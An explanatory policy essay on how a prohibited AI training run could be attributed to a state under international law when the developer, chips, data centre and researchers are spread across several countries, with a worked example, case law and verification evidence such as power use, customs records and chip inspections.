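# Attributing a prohibited AI training run to a state when the firm, chips and staff are in different countries

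## Who takes part in a training run, and what attributing it to a state means

A training run is the process that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would forbid some runs, usually the largest, arguing that very capable models could endanger everyone. Such agreements bind states, but companies do most of the training. A company can have its headquarters in one country, rent chips that a firm in a second country owns and keeps in a third, and employ its researchers in a fourth. Attribution means establishing who carried out a forbidden run and which state is responsible for it. No agreement that bans training runs appears to be in force as of mid-October 2026. The White House accord that six US companies signed in September contains voluntary commitments, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White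 House Accord*, and a new campaign is still demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

### What happens in a training run

A training run produces a file of numbers, the model's weights, which usually start out random. Software passes batches of data through the model, compares its output with the correct output, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. Nearly all of this is plain arithmetic, which specialised processors such as Nvidia's H100 do in parallel. The size of a run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each of which is one addition or multiplication. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) put the training of that year's most powerful systems at about 10^25 FLOP.

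How long a run lasts depends on how many chips share the work and how fast each one is, so a developer with fewer chips can, within practical limits, do the same total computation by taking longer. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates that the largest models took tens of thousands of cutting-edge chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. A project on that scale needs one or more data centres, which are buildings with the power and cooling to keep the chips running. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that sites with about 5,000 chips each could train a large model together, and they expect anyone hiding a prohibited run to consider splitting it up this way.

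Chips can be counted and stay in known or discoverable places for the length of the run, whereas anyone with access to the weights can copy them to another country. Finding a model on a company's servers therefore does not prove that the company trained it, since it may have bought or stolen the weights.

### The parties and what each controls

At least six kinds of party can have a hand in a run, and knowledge of what happened lies scattered among them.

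| Party | What it controls | What it need not know |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which model to train, on what data and at what size; when to start and stop | Exactly where rented chips stand |
| Researchers | The training code and the daily conduct of the run | Who pays, and through which companies |
| Chip owner | Title to the processors; whom to rent them to and on what terms | What the customer computes |
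| Data-centre operator | The building, its power, and physical access to the machines | Who the chip owner's customers are |
| Cloud reseller | The contract with the final customer, for capacity it has itself rented | What the customer computes |
| Chip supplier | The first sale, and later repairs and software updates | Where the chips go after resale |

One company may fill several of these roles. If a large technology firm designs the model, owns the chips and runs the building, it is easy to say who carried out the training run. The roles can also be divided further than the table shows. Harack and colleagues point out that one institution may train a model, another may fine-tune it (adjust it for a purpose, with far less computing) and a third may deploy it.

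Only the developer and its senior researchers need to know the run's size and purpose, and they have the least physical presence at the site. Inspectors at the data centre will meet the operator's technicians and count the chip owner's hardware, but the developer, which decided to carry out the run, may have no employees nearby.

### A worked case

A hypothetical training run uses 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP on 40,000 H100-class chips. The developer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its chain of ownership, has its headquarters in State A. A subsidiary registered in State B signs the contract for the computing. The chips belong to a cloud company from State C and are in a data centre in State D. The researchers work in States A and E. An agreement bans runs above 10^26 FLOP. Suppose for now that it binds all five states and that nobody has authorised an exception.

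Assume that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, where "useful" leaves out the time a chip spends waiting for data or for other chips. Then:

- 40,000 × (4 × 10^14) = 1.6 × 10^19 operations a second for the whole cluster
- (1.5 × 10^26) ÷ (1.6 × 10^19) = 9.375 × 10^6 seconds
- 9,375,000 ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day = about 108 days

The speed per chip is the least certain figure here. At 3 × 10^14, the same run would take about 145 days, but the total computation would not change, so the run would still be a breach. At the assumed speed, the developer uses roughly 104 million chip-hours (one chip-hour is one chip running for an hour).

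The cluster passes the limit of 10^26 FLOP after 6.25 million seconds, a little over 72 days. A cloud company that checked the account on day 60 would have seen about 8.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is within the rules if the limit applies only to computing already done. Whoever decided to continue past day 72 committed the breach, and the only record of that decision may be a message between two people in State A.

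Training runs could soon reach this limit. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists, the computing used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. At that pace, a run ten times the size of the largest of 2024 would come about 20 months after it.

Whether a training run has broken a compute limit can depend on who counts as the developer. Suppose one company trains a model to 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP and hands the weights to another, which adds 0.7 × 10^26. Each company has stayed under the limit, but the finished model's total of 1.5 × 10^26 exceeds it. Harack and colleagues include the starting weights in what they call a training plan, the full set of inputs from which someone could reproduce a model. They suggest, as one possible rule, that anyone who declares a new model should show that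 its initial weights came from a verifiable source of randomness. That would expose the handover but leave open whether the two companies had carried out one run together or two lawful ones.

### Three questions

A verifier, the state or international body that checks compliance, must find out whether a prohibited run took place, who carried it out, and which state answers for it. Chips, power use and computing records are mostly evidence of whether a run took place. Factual attribution means identifying the people and organisations behind the run and where they acted. Legal attribution is the further step of treating conduct as the act of a state under international law. A private company's conduct qualifies only in narrow circumstances, such as when the state directed or controlled the particular operation. A state may also have to answer for a run that was not its own act, because it failed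 in a duty to take reasonable steps against it. A state that must answer for a run on either ground is an accountable state.

Investigators can settle one of these without settling the others, and they need not take them in order. Suppose inspectors in State D read the computing records and find a single job of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. They have established that the run happened, but the customer named on the contract is a subsidiary in B that may have no staff, so they still don't know who directed it. If the parent company in A admits everything, factual attribution is complete, but A's government can still reply that it gave no order and knew nothing. Forty thousand chips ran on D's territory for 108 days, and if D had a duty to watch for that, the verifier can ask what D did to meet that duty before anyone has established who the customer was.

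More than one state may be responsible for the run, or none may be. The government of A can argue that the computing took place abroad, and the government of B that it only keeps a company register. C can say that its company was renting out equipment in the ordinary course of business, D that it only supplied a building and electricity to a foreign firm, and E that its only connection to the run is that some of its residents write code. None of these arguments is absurd. If a tribunal accepted all of them, no state would be responsible even though the agreement had been broken.

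### How far the verification papers reach

Most of the published work on verifying AI agreements concerns detection. Wasil and colleagues describe ten methods, from satellite images to chips that report their own use, for detecting unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. They leave the question of how states should react to a breach to later work. Scher and Thiergart also exclude enforcement. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six largely independent layers of verification, some in hardware and some that rely on staff and intelligence services, but they do not cover penalties either. It is reasonable to study detection first, since nobody can be blamed for a breach that nobody can detect. But studies that leave out enforcement can also leave unclear who should be held responsible.

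This work usually treats a state and what lies within its borders as the unit. Scher and Thiergart ask how the governments of the United States and China would check each other under a bilateral deal, and they assume that states take part in the major AI projects. Under their simplest scheme, each country reports the data centres on its territory that house AI chips, counts the chips, and keeps a registry of where they are and who owns them. Inspectors check a random sample. Scher and Thiergart also favour gathering chips in fewer places, and say the benefit depends mainly on where the chips are, "rather than who owns them or uses them". That is right for detection, but housing the chips in fewer countries makes attribution harder, because more developers will be using chips outside their own country.

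Harack and colleagues define the "Prover", the party that must demonstrate compliance, as a state. They focus on technical rules for AI development partly because they think a well-established literature already covers how to regulate institutions and individuals verifiably. Baker and colleagues allow the Prover to be a private institution or a government, and a government could constrain the companies on its territory.

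Under their framework, a verifier checks that every declared large-scale use of computing complies with the rules, and that no undeclared large-scale use exists. If both hold for a given party, it cannot have carried out a large forbidden run. The verifier can therefore clear a whole country without learning any customer's name. But the approach falls short in the worked case, because a verifier who counts chips on State A's soil finds nothing wrong even though A's company ordered the run.

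Baker and colleagues would close part of this gap by requiring declarations from organisations that *use* large clusters as well as from those that own them. The developer would then have to declare its use of chips in D, provided that the duty covers use abroad and somebody has settled whether the "user" is the parent in A or the subsidiary in B. Their proposal largely leaves out rules on company ownership. It also defines a cluster as chips that a single entity controls, so when a run is dispersed, the verifier may have to find out who controls the chips before it can tell whether there is a cluster to declare.

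Inspections are also harder when inspectors need access in several states. Wasil and colleagues class inspections as methods that need the approval of the suspected nation, and they refer to only one. In the worked case, D can open the data centre, but the researchers are in A and E, the cloud company's head office is in C, and the subsidiary's papers are in B. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could presume a violation where a party refuses to cooperate, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation. With five states involved, the presumption might fall on the wrong one. C might have no part in the run but still refuse to open its company's books, to protect the company's other customers.

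In these papers, dispersed parties appear mostly as a way to evade detection. Wasil and colleagues list shell companies as a way to defeat financial monitoring, and development inside an organisation not registered as an AI developer as a way to avoid inspections. Baker and colleagues address attribution directly, in a table of broader challenges. They ask how to tell whether a cloud provider or its customer is to blame, and whether a government stood behind a company's violation. They suggest requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations, since these parties should notice a violation on their own chips or territory sooner than an international verifier would. Suspicion then falls on the party named in the report, or on the provider or government itself if it fails to report.

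This would help, though the inference is weaker than it first looks. A provider may stay silent because it saw nothing. Confidential computing, a security feature in recent AI chips, is usually used to hide a customer's work from the cloud company that runs it. A complicit host could also report early to clear itself. And the scheme helps divide blame only between provider and customer, or between a company and the government of the country where the chips are. It does little to show whether State A is responsible, since neither the company nor the chips are there.

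The UN Scientific Advisory Board comes closer to the dispersed case. It warns in its brief that developers can rent data-centre capacity in other jurisdictions to get round checks that depend on where chips are. It also describes a system in which a developer notifies "their host government or a designated international body" before training a highly capable model, and the computing provider confirms the notification before granting access. Such a system would show where a run takes place and who is behind it, which is most of factual attribution. But for the developer in the worked case, "host government" could mean A, B or D. If the subsidiary notifies B and the cloud company in C confirms that a notification exists, everyone has followed the procedure, even though neither the state where the chips are running nor the state where the decisions are made has been told about the run.

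## When international law makes a state answer for a private company's training run

If State A's government truthfully denies ordering the run or knowing about it, the run is not A's act under the general rules of international law, though A may still have broken a duty of its own. The standard statement of these rules is the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The 59 articles are not a treaty, but international courts apply many of them as customary law, the unwritten law that binds all states.

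Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation that binds it. The Articles provide general rules on attribution, but the obligation would have to come from an AI agreement. A government's failure to act can also be a wrongful act, but only if the agreement required it to act.

Unless a state has given a special undertaking, international law treats private conduct as the state's own only in the situations that the Articles list. So neither the parent's headquarters in A nor the subsidiary's registration in B turns the run into a state act. The Commission notes that the law could instead attribute to a state everything its nationals, residents and registered companies do, which in the worked case would attribute the run to A, B, C and E. It says the law avoids this both to limit responsibility to what a state does as an organisation and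 to recognise that people often act on their own account.

### When the run is the state's own act

The clearest case is a training run by part of the government. Under Article 4, the conduct of any state organ, such as a ministry, an army laboratory or a provincial agency, is the state's conduct. If the developer were a laboratory inside A's defence ministry, A would be responsible for the run wherever the chips were. Under Article 7, this holds even if the laboratory disobeyed its orders. A director who had permission to train up to 10^26 FLOP and let the run continue past that limit would still have acted in an official capacity. A state is also responsible for a body that in fact works as an organ, even if the state's own law doesn't call it one.

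The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that hears disputes between states, treats a private group as equivalent to a state organ if the group is completely dependent on the state and merely its instrument. The test appears in the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), on the Bosnia Genocide case. Few AI companies would meet it, because a developer with outside investors, other customers and a board that can refuse the government's requests has its own autonomy.

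Article 5 covers bodies outside the government that a state's law has given public powers. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers, whose policing counts as the state's conduct but whose ticket sales do not. Training a model for sale is closer to selling tickets, even when the government is the main customer, because buying a product does not give the seller public powers. The article could matter more for checking runs. If B's law empowered a private auditor to certify that runs stayed under the limit, a false certificate might count as B's own act.

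Most disputes over a private developer would depend on Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it has to concern the conduct that broke the rule. An order from A's government to train past 10^26 FLOP would make the run A's act, even though the developer is private and training models is not a public function. A tax break, a research grant or early access to chips would not make the run A's act.

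State ownership is not enough either, because the Commission treats a state-owned company as separate from the state in most circumstances. The exceptions are a company that exercises public powers, one that the state used to bring about a particular result, and one that is merely a device for fraud or evasion. The Commission cites a claim over property seized by Iran's national oil company, where the seizure was not attributable to Iran because there was no proof that Iran had used its ownership to direct it. If A's government held 60 per cent of the developer's shares, a verifier would still need something like the minutes of a board meeting at which A's representatives voted to exceed the limit.

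Attribution is harder when a government orders a lawful run and the company exceeds the order. Suppose A's government commissions a model of 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP and the developer, hoping for a better product, continues to 1.5 × 10^26. The Commission says that a state that gives lawful instructions to private persons does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. Attribution depends on whether the excess was incidental to the task or clearly went beyond it. But if officials had effective control of the run while it was under way, A would be responsible even if the developer ignored a particular instruction. A government that closely supervises a project therefore takes on more legal risk than one that only funds it.

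### How much control is enough

In 1986 the ICJ decided Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contras, rebels who depended heavily on American money and support. The Court found the United States responsible for its own support of the rebels but declined to attribute all of their conduct to it. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had *effective control* of the military or paramilitary operations in which the violations took place, not just general control over a group that depended on it.

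Thirteen years later, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, the Appeals Chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a looser test. It saw no reason to require a high threshold in every situation. Under its test, a state has *overall control* of an armed group if it helps plan and supervise the group's military operations, in addition to financing and equipping it.

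The ICJ kept to the effective control test in the Bosnia Genocide case of 2007. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 Bosnian Muslim men after capturing Srebrenica in July 1995. The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia had given these forces considerable military and financial support and had paid some of their officers' salaries, but the Court did not attribute the genocide to it. Bosnia had to show that Yugoslavia had given instructions or exercised effective control for each operation in which the violations occurred. All the indications were that members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff had decided on the killings without Yugoslavia's instructions or effective control.

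*The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment* (Cassese, 2007) identifies two grounds on which the Court refused to apply overall control. First, the tribunal tries individuals and had used the test to decide whether an armed conflict was international. A state could be involved enough in a war to make it international without every act in it being attributable to that state. Second, as a matter of principle, a state is responsible only for its own conduct, and the judges thought that overall control stretched the connection between the conduct of a state's organs and its responsibility almost to breaking point.

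Cassese, one of the judges in the Tadić appeal, disagreed and defended the looser test of overall control. Vice-President Al-Khasawneh also disagreed, in a dissenting opinion published with the judgment (International Court of Justice, 2007). He considered effective control unsuitable, and overall control more appropriate, where a state and a group share the aim of committing international crimes.

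The choice of test could decide a case about a training run. If A's government paid half of the developer's costs, and its officials attended the planning meetings, approved the yearly research programme and reviewed progress, overall control would at least be arguable. However, the tribunal devised that test for armed groups, not companies. To establish effective control, a verifier would have to connect the officials to this particular run. Even then, the parties could dispute whether "the operation" was the whole 108 days of training or the decision to continue past day 72.

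Al-Khasawneh's concern applies here too. A government that wants a forbidden model can support a friendly developer and follow its plans without ever giving an order. But governments also subsidise and supervise a great deal of legitimate AI research, and under the overall control test many of them might be held responsible for runs they did not want. Either way, a state in A's place would rely on the Court's position, so an agreement that depended on Article 8 to cover private developers would cover very few of them.

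### Adopting a run, assisting one, and sharing responsibility

A state can become responsible for a private act after the event by adopting it. The ICJ did not treat the militants' initial seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in 1979 as Iran's act. But it regarded the occupation as an act of the Iranian state once Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities had approved it and decided to prolong it. Article 11 likewise applies if a state acknowledges conduct and adopts it as its own, and the Commission stresses that mere approval is not enough.

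If A's president only congratulated the developer on its new model, A would not have adopted the run. If A's government discovered the run on day 80 and announced that it was now a national project and would continue, A probably would have adopted it. The Commission sees good reason to apply an unequivocal adoption retroactively, so A could become responsible for the earlier weeks as well. Taking custody of the finished weights to stop them from spreading need not amount to adoption, because a government can do that while disowning the run.

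Article 16 covers only aid that one state gives to *another state* for a wrongful act. If the run is attributable only to a private developer, State D, which supplied the site, has not assisted a wrongful state act. The article becomes relevant once a verifier has attributed the run to A, for instance because A ordered it. D would then be responsible for its help if it knew the circumstances, meant to facilitate the breach and was itself bound by the ban. Its help must have contributed significantly to the breach but need not have been essential.

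The Commission's examples include states that let another country's aircraft use their airfields for an attack. Libya accused the United Kingdom of this in 1986, after American planes flew from British bases to bomb Tripoli, and the United Kingdom replied that the raid was lawful self-defence. A host state could similarly argue that A's run was authorised. The ICJ also will not decide a claim if it would first have to rule on the conduct of an absent state that has not consented, so D might avoid judgment for assisting A if A stays out of the case.

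More than one state can be responsible for the same run. Under Article 47, each is separately responsible, and the involvement of the others does not reduce its responsibility. If A and D set up a joint institute that did the training, other parties to the agreement could pursue either. Nauru, for example, sued Australia alone over the mining of its phosphate lands, although Australia had administered the island with two other states. The Court allowed the claim to go ahead. Australia then agreed in a settlement to pay a sum equal to the whole claim, and the other two governments later contributed.

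The states in the worked case are more likely to have committed different wrongs than the same one. D might have failed to inspect a data centre, and A to regulate a company. Article 47 does not cover separate wrongs, but the Commission's commentary says that a tribunal judges each state on its own conduct and its own obligations. The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (Nollkaemper et al., 2020) would go further and treat states as sharing responsibility when their separate wrongs contribute to one indivisible injury. These principles are a scholarly proposal, however, and a prohibited run may not have injured anyone yet. Even without an injured state, Article 48 allows any party to an agreement that protects a collective interest to demand that a breach stop, and a ban on dangerous training runs would almost certainly be such an agreement.

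### When the state failed to prevent the run

Even if the run remains a private act, a state can also be responsible for what its government did or failed to do about it. In the Tehran case, Iran was responsible for the first phase of the embassy's occupation, before it adopted the militants' conduct, because it had not done enough to protect the building or end the seizure.

The founding case on a host state's responsibility is *Corfu Channel*, which the ICJ decided in 1949. Two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. The Court never established who had laid them, though the Commission writes that it appears to have been Yugoslavia. The Court still held Albania responsible, because Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. The Court said that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that infringe the rights of other states.

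Investigators would also need to establish what State D's government knew, whoever the developer turned out to be. The Court refused to presume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory, though it was willing to infer knowledge from the circumstances. D's government almost certainly knows about a building with 40,000 AI chips in it, but it may well not know that one customer has been running a single job there for 73 days.

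In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the Court considered how much effort a state owes to prevent harm. Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised mills on the river that forms their border, and the one that went into operation belonged to a Finnish company. As in the worked case, the business was foreign and the claim was against its host state. The Court treated prevention as a matter of due diligence, which requires a state to have suitable rules, enforce them vigilantly, and monitor private operators as well as public ones. By that standard, a government that banned large runs but never inspected a data centre would fall short.

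The Commission describes duties of prevention as usually "best efforts obligations", under which a state must take all reasonable or necessary measures but need not guarantee that the event will never happen. If a developer deceived a competent inspectorate, the host state would not be in breach of its due diligence duty merely because the run took place.

The Bosnia Genocide judgment is more useful against State A than *Corfu Channel* or *Pulp Mills*, which are not much help because the chips were not on State A's territory. The International Court of Justice found that Yugoslavia had not committed the genocide but held, by twelve votes to three, that it had failed to prevent it, even though the killings took place in another country. Yugoslavia had more influence over the Bosnian Serb forces than any other party to the Genocide Convention, and it could hardly have been unaware of the serious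 risk. It had the means to act and manifestly did not use them. Bosnia did not have to prove that using them would have prevented the genocide.

A's government has similar influence over a company with its headquarters and directors in A. It can pass laws that bind the company, demand its records, and fine or prosecute its managers. If A had a duty to prevent prohibited runs, and had received intelligence reports or company filings indicating that a very large one was under way abroad, the chips' location in D would be a weak defence. However, Yugoslavia's duty came from a treaty on genocide, and A would need to have accepted a similar duty for training runs.

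The Court in that case awarded Bosnia no compensation, only a formal declaration of the breach, because it could not conclude with enough certainty that Yugoslavia would have prevented the genocide if it had tried. A state found to have neglected its duty over a training run might also face only a declaration, unless the agreement set other consequences.

In July 2025 the ICJ gave an advisory opinion on climate change, where most of the harmful activity is also private. Such opinions are not binding, but this one was unanimous, which according to the American Society of International Law (ASIL) has happened only five times. Clifford Chance's *The ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate* (2025) highlights the conclusion that inadequate regulation of private actors may breach a state's obligations. The law firm Slaughter and May explains that a state's failure to exercise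 due diligence, for example by not regulating emissions, may itself be a wrongful act attributable to that state. This reasoning does not require proof that an oil company was acting for the government. Similarly, A could be responsible for having no law on large training runs without being responsible for the run itself.

The opinion also addresses harm with many contributors. The Court observed that scientists can quantify each state's contribution to global emissions, although Judge Nolte wrote in a separate declaration that science cannot determine the extent of wrongfulness. A training run is harder to divide, because emissions from different countries are similar quantities that add up to a total, whereas the five states in the worked case are linked to different ingredients of one run. D would bear all of the responsibility if a tribunal divided it by where the computing took place,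 but nearly all would fall on A if the tribunal went by where the decisions were made. The climate opinion's practice of judging each state by its own failure, without first working out its percentage of the whole, does carry over.

These general duties might apply even without an AI agreement. Another law firm, Gilbert + Tobin, notes that the Court confirmed a customary duty to prevent significant transboundary harm and held that, for the climate, states owe this duty to the international community as a whole. A claimant could argue that training an extremely capable model creates a risk of such harm, but it would have to prove that risk for the particular run, and experts would disagree about it. If a treaty limit of 10^26 FLOP were in force, the claimant could instead prove that the run exceeded it.

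### How the wording of the agreement changes the result

Three phrases that drafters might use lead to very different outcomes. The table shows the outcome of each in the worked case, assuming that all five states are parties and that no government ordered, controlled or adopted the run.

| State and its link to the run | "Shall not conduct" | "Shall not permit on its territory" | "Shall prevent its nationals and companies from conducting" |
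|---|---|---|---|
| A: parent company, some researchers | No breach | No breach, if the "run" means the computing | Breach, if A did too little about the parent |
| B: subsidiary that signed the contract | No breach | No breach | Breach, if the subsidiary "conducted" the run and B did too little |
| C: cloud company that owns the chips | No breach | No breach | Probably no breach, unless renting out chips counts as conducting |
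| D: data centre | No breach | Breach, if D knew or should have known and did not act | No breach, unless the operator is D's company and counts as conducting |
| E: other researchers | No breach | No breach, if the "run" means the computing | Doubtful; depends on their nationality and role |

**"Shall not conduct"** bans the state's own runs. To hold A responsible, a verifier would have to prove that the developer was an organ of A, or that A's government ordered, controlled or adopted the run. Without that proof, nobody is in breach even though the forbidden run took place. A claimant could argue that a ban on conducting runs implies a duty to stop others from conducting them, because the agreement would otherwise be pointless. A tribunal might agree, but the respondent would answer that the drafters could have written such a duty and did not. It is safer to infer a ban on conducting runs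 from a duty to prevent them, because the ICJ held in the Bosnia Genocide case that a duty to prevent genocide necessarily includes a duty not to commit it.

If the agreement says that a state **"shall not permit on its territory"** a prohibited run, the accountable state is the host, D, and the verifier can start from something it can inspect. It has to prove that the run took place in D and that D permitted it. The second point is open to argument. D certainly permits a run if it licenses one, or learns of it and lets it continue. It is less clear whether D permits a run that it could have discovered but did not, so a drafter who wants to include that case should write "knew or should have known" into the text. Because some of the developer's staff wrote code in A and E, the agreement also needs to say whether a run takes place only where the chips do the computing or also where people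 direct it. If D never joined the agreement, this wording leaves no state responsible, because a treaty does not bind states outside it.

The wording **"shall prevent its nationals and companies from conducting"** covers what a developer does abroad, and is the only one of the three phrases that clearly gives A a duty to prevent the run. The verifier must show that the parent company conducted the run, that A knew or ought to have known of a serious risk that it would, and that A failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it. A could dispute that the company responsible was its own. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the ICJ linked a company to the state where it was incorporated and had its registered office, and not to the state of its shareholders. By that test the subsidiary belongs to B, so A would say that B's company carried out the run, while B would say that it knew nothing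 about it. An agreement could avoid this by placing the duty on the state of the ultimate parent company. The phrase also gives D no duty to stop a foreign company from training on its territory.

Drafters can combine these. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states to develop chemical weapons themselves, requires them to prohibit private persons on their territory from doing so, and requires them to extend their criminal law to their nationals abroad. The last duty applies to "natural persons", meaning human beings. If an AI agreement copied it, A would have to make the run a crime for any of the developer's managers who are its citizens, but would not have to make it a crime for the company.

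The wording of a ban also affects the date of the breach. Preparing for a wrongful act is not usually wrongful. When Czechoslovakia built works to divert the Danube, the ICJ found no breach until it dammed the river. Renting 40,000 chips would therefore be lawful under a ban on completed computing, and a host that stopped the job on day 70 would have met its duty. If the run continued past day 72, Article 15 might apply. It covers obligations under which a series of acts is wrongful only in the aggregate, such as the prohibition of apartheid. Once enough acts have accumulated, the breach extends back to the first of them. If a tribunal treated a limit on total computing this way, a state that had conducted the run would be in breach for all 108 days. The Commission had much graver wrongs in mind, though. A drafter who wants early intervention would do better to forbid *starting* a run that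 is planned to exceed the limit.

### The host that did not know

A duty of reasonable effort is lightest for states with little ability to detect a prohibited run, which are also the states where a developer with something to hide would most like to operate. Suppose State D is poor, has recently attracted its first large data centre and employs nobody who can read a computing log. If the developer also uses confidential computing, D's government can truthfully say that it did not know about the run and had few means of finding out. Under a best-efforts standard, that may be a complete defence. That defence also gives D a reason not to hire inspectors, because their findings would take it away.

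General law already narrows this excuse a little. A state cannot rely on its own legislation to justify a breach, so D cannot plead that its statutes give officials no right to enter a private building. *Corfu Channel* also makes the excuse harder to use for a government that ignores obvious signs. Neither point helps much against a state that passed a sensible law but lacks the staff to enforce it.

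The better answer is to give hosts more specific duties. The agreement could require each state to keep a register of chips and admit inspectors, as in Scher and Thiergart's scheme. It could also require each state to report monthly how much computing the largest jobs have used. D would then be in breach if no report arrived, and nobody would need to prove what D knew, who the developer was or even that a prohibited run had taken place. This is an advantage over a bare duty to prevent, which a state can breach only if the event occurs, as the Court held in the Bosnia Genocide case.

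Reporting would also give governments the knowledge that due diligence depends on. A report on day 60 of the worked case would show one job still running, about twelve days from the limit. A government that had received it could no longer call the breach unforeseeable.

Specific duties have two weaknesses. First, a state without inspectors may not be able to perform them either, and holding it responsible for a missing report does not give it inspectors. Second, breaches of procedure tend to have mild consequences. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court found that Uruguay had failed to inform and notify as its treaty with Argentina required, but not that it had breached its duties to prevent pollution. The Court considered a declaration of the breach sufficient redress, and the mill continued to operate. If D's only breach is an unfiled report, other states may find it hard to justify a response as severe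 as they would want for the run itself, unless the agreement makes a host that fails to report responsible for whatever its data centres were doing.

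## Evidence of where the chips are and who owns them

Before a verifier can hold a host state to its duties, it must show that the chips were on that state's territory. This is usually the easiest part of attribution, because forty thousand AI chips need a building, a large power supply and a seller, and all three generate records that the developer does not control.

### Finding the building

Nvidia rates an H100 at 700 watts, so the chips in the worked case draw up to 28 megawatts (MW). The servers' other components, the network equipment and the cooling might bring the whole site to 50 MW.

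Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the operator must remove. Wasil and colleagues therefore consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed sites. Ordinary satellite photographs can resolve objects less than a metre across, so they can show specialised cooling units and deliveries of equipment. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, already uses satellite images to check what governments tell it and to plan its visits. An operator trying to hide a data centre could build it underground, release its heat into a large body of water, or put it inside a power station.

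Nobody appears to have published measurements of how often these methods find hidden data centres, or how often they mistake other buildings for them. The case for the methods rests on nuclear precedents and physics. A positive finding is still useful because inspectors can visit the site. But if analysts search a country's satellite images and find nothing, they cannot say how likely they were to spot a hidden data centre if one existed.

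Electricity companies know where most large data centres are. Malaysia has 117 approved data centre projects with a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 MW, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that only 55 of them were operating in November 2026. A 50 MW site would be about 0.2 per cent of the total, too small to identify from national figures, but the file on its grid connection would normally give an address, an applicant and a capacity.

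Power use is a poor way to count chips, however. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that chips do not necessarily draw their rated power, that ratings differ between models (Nvidia's B200 is rated at 1,000 watts) and that an outsider does not know how much power goes to cooling and other equipment. If a site draws 50 MW and the verifier knows that its chips are H100s, it holds about 45,000 of them at 1.1 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, or about 31,000 at 1.6 kilowatts. Either estimate shows that a very large run was possible there, but the range is too wide to reveal whether someone has removed 5,000 chips.

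If the developer split the run between eight sites of 5,000 chips, each site would draw only about 6 MW and be much harder to tell from an ordinary commercial data centre. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, partly for this reason and partly because few companies make advanced chips, which makes the supply chain easier to watch.

### What customs records show

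Customs data can show that a country is importing far more AI chips than its declared data centres need. They are less useful for showing where the chips are now. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, acknowledged in November 2026 that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, legally imported chips and then shipped them abroad. In such cases the import papers and the data centre are real, but the chips are in another country.

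The verifier therefore also needs records of chips leaving the country. Malaysia does not require a licence to import AI chips, but since July 2025 it has required a permit to re-export American ones, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. The lack of a permit is some evidence that the chips stayed, though a smuggler would not apply for one. In mid-November the trade ministry was still checking with customs whether certain chips had left.

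The exporting country holds a second set of records. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Each application should create a record of the buyer and the destination. Qualifying firms with headquarters in the United States are exempt, so this record will be missing for some of the largest data centres. Chips made in the country where they are used leave no customs record.

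### Following a chip from the factory to the rack

Chips become harder to trace through records each time they are resold. According to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, some customers buy Nvidia's chips directly and others buy them from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro. The rest go through a handful of big distributors, which sell to many scattered resellers. An auditor can pick some chips at random and compare the export licence, invoice and end-user statement with the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse's receiving log. Once a foreign reseller owns the chips, the auditor needs that company's records, and probably its government's cooperation, to continue tracing them. Forged papers and obscure corporate structures also make audits harder, and Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low.

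They rate on-site inspection as high. Inspectors go to the data centre with a list of the serial numbers that should be there and check a random sample, which can be small. Suppose the owner has secretly moved 4,000 of 40,000 chips. Each number the inspectors pick has a 10 per cent chance of belonging to a missing chip, so the probability that 30 checks find at least one is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96 per cent. If only 400 chips were missing, the inspectors would need about 300 checks for similar odds.

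This arithmetic works only if the inspectors' list is accurate and the servers in the racks are real. US export files show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it has on site today, and the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators set up non-working replica servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, in place of machines that had already gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during an inspection. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports that about $510 million of equipment was allegedly diverted within a few weeks of 2025. No court has yet upheld these accusations,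 but they explain why Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check that the machines work. A powered-on chip can prove its identity with a cryptographic key, which is much harder to copy than a sticker.

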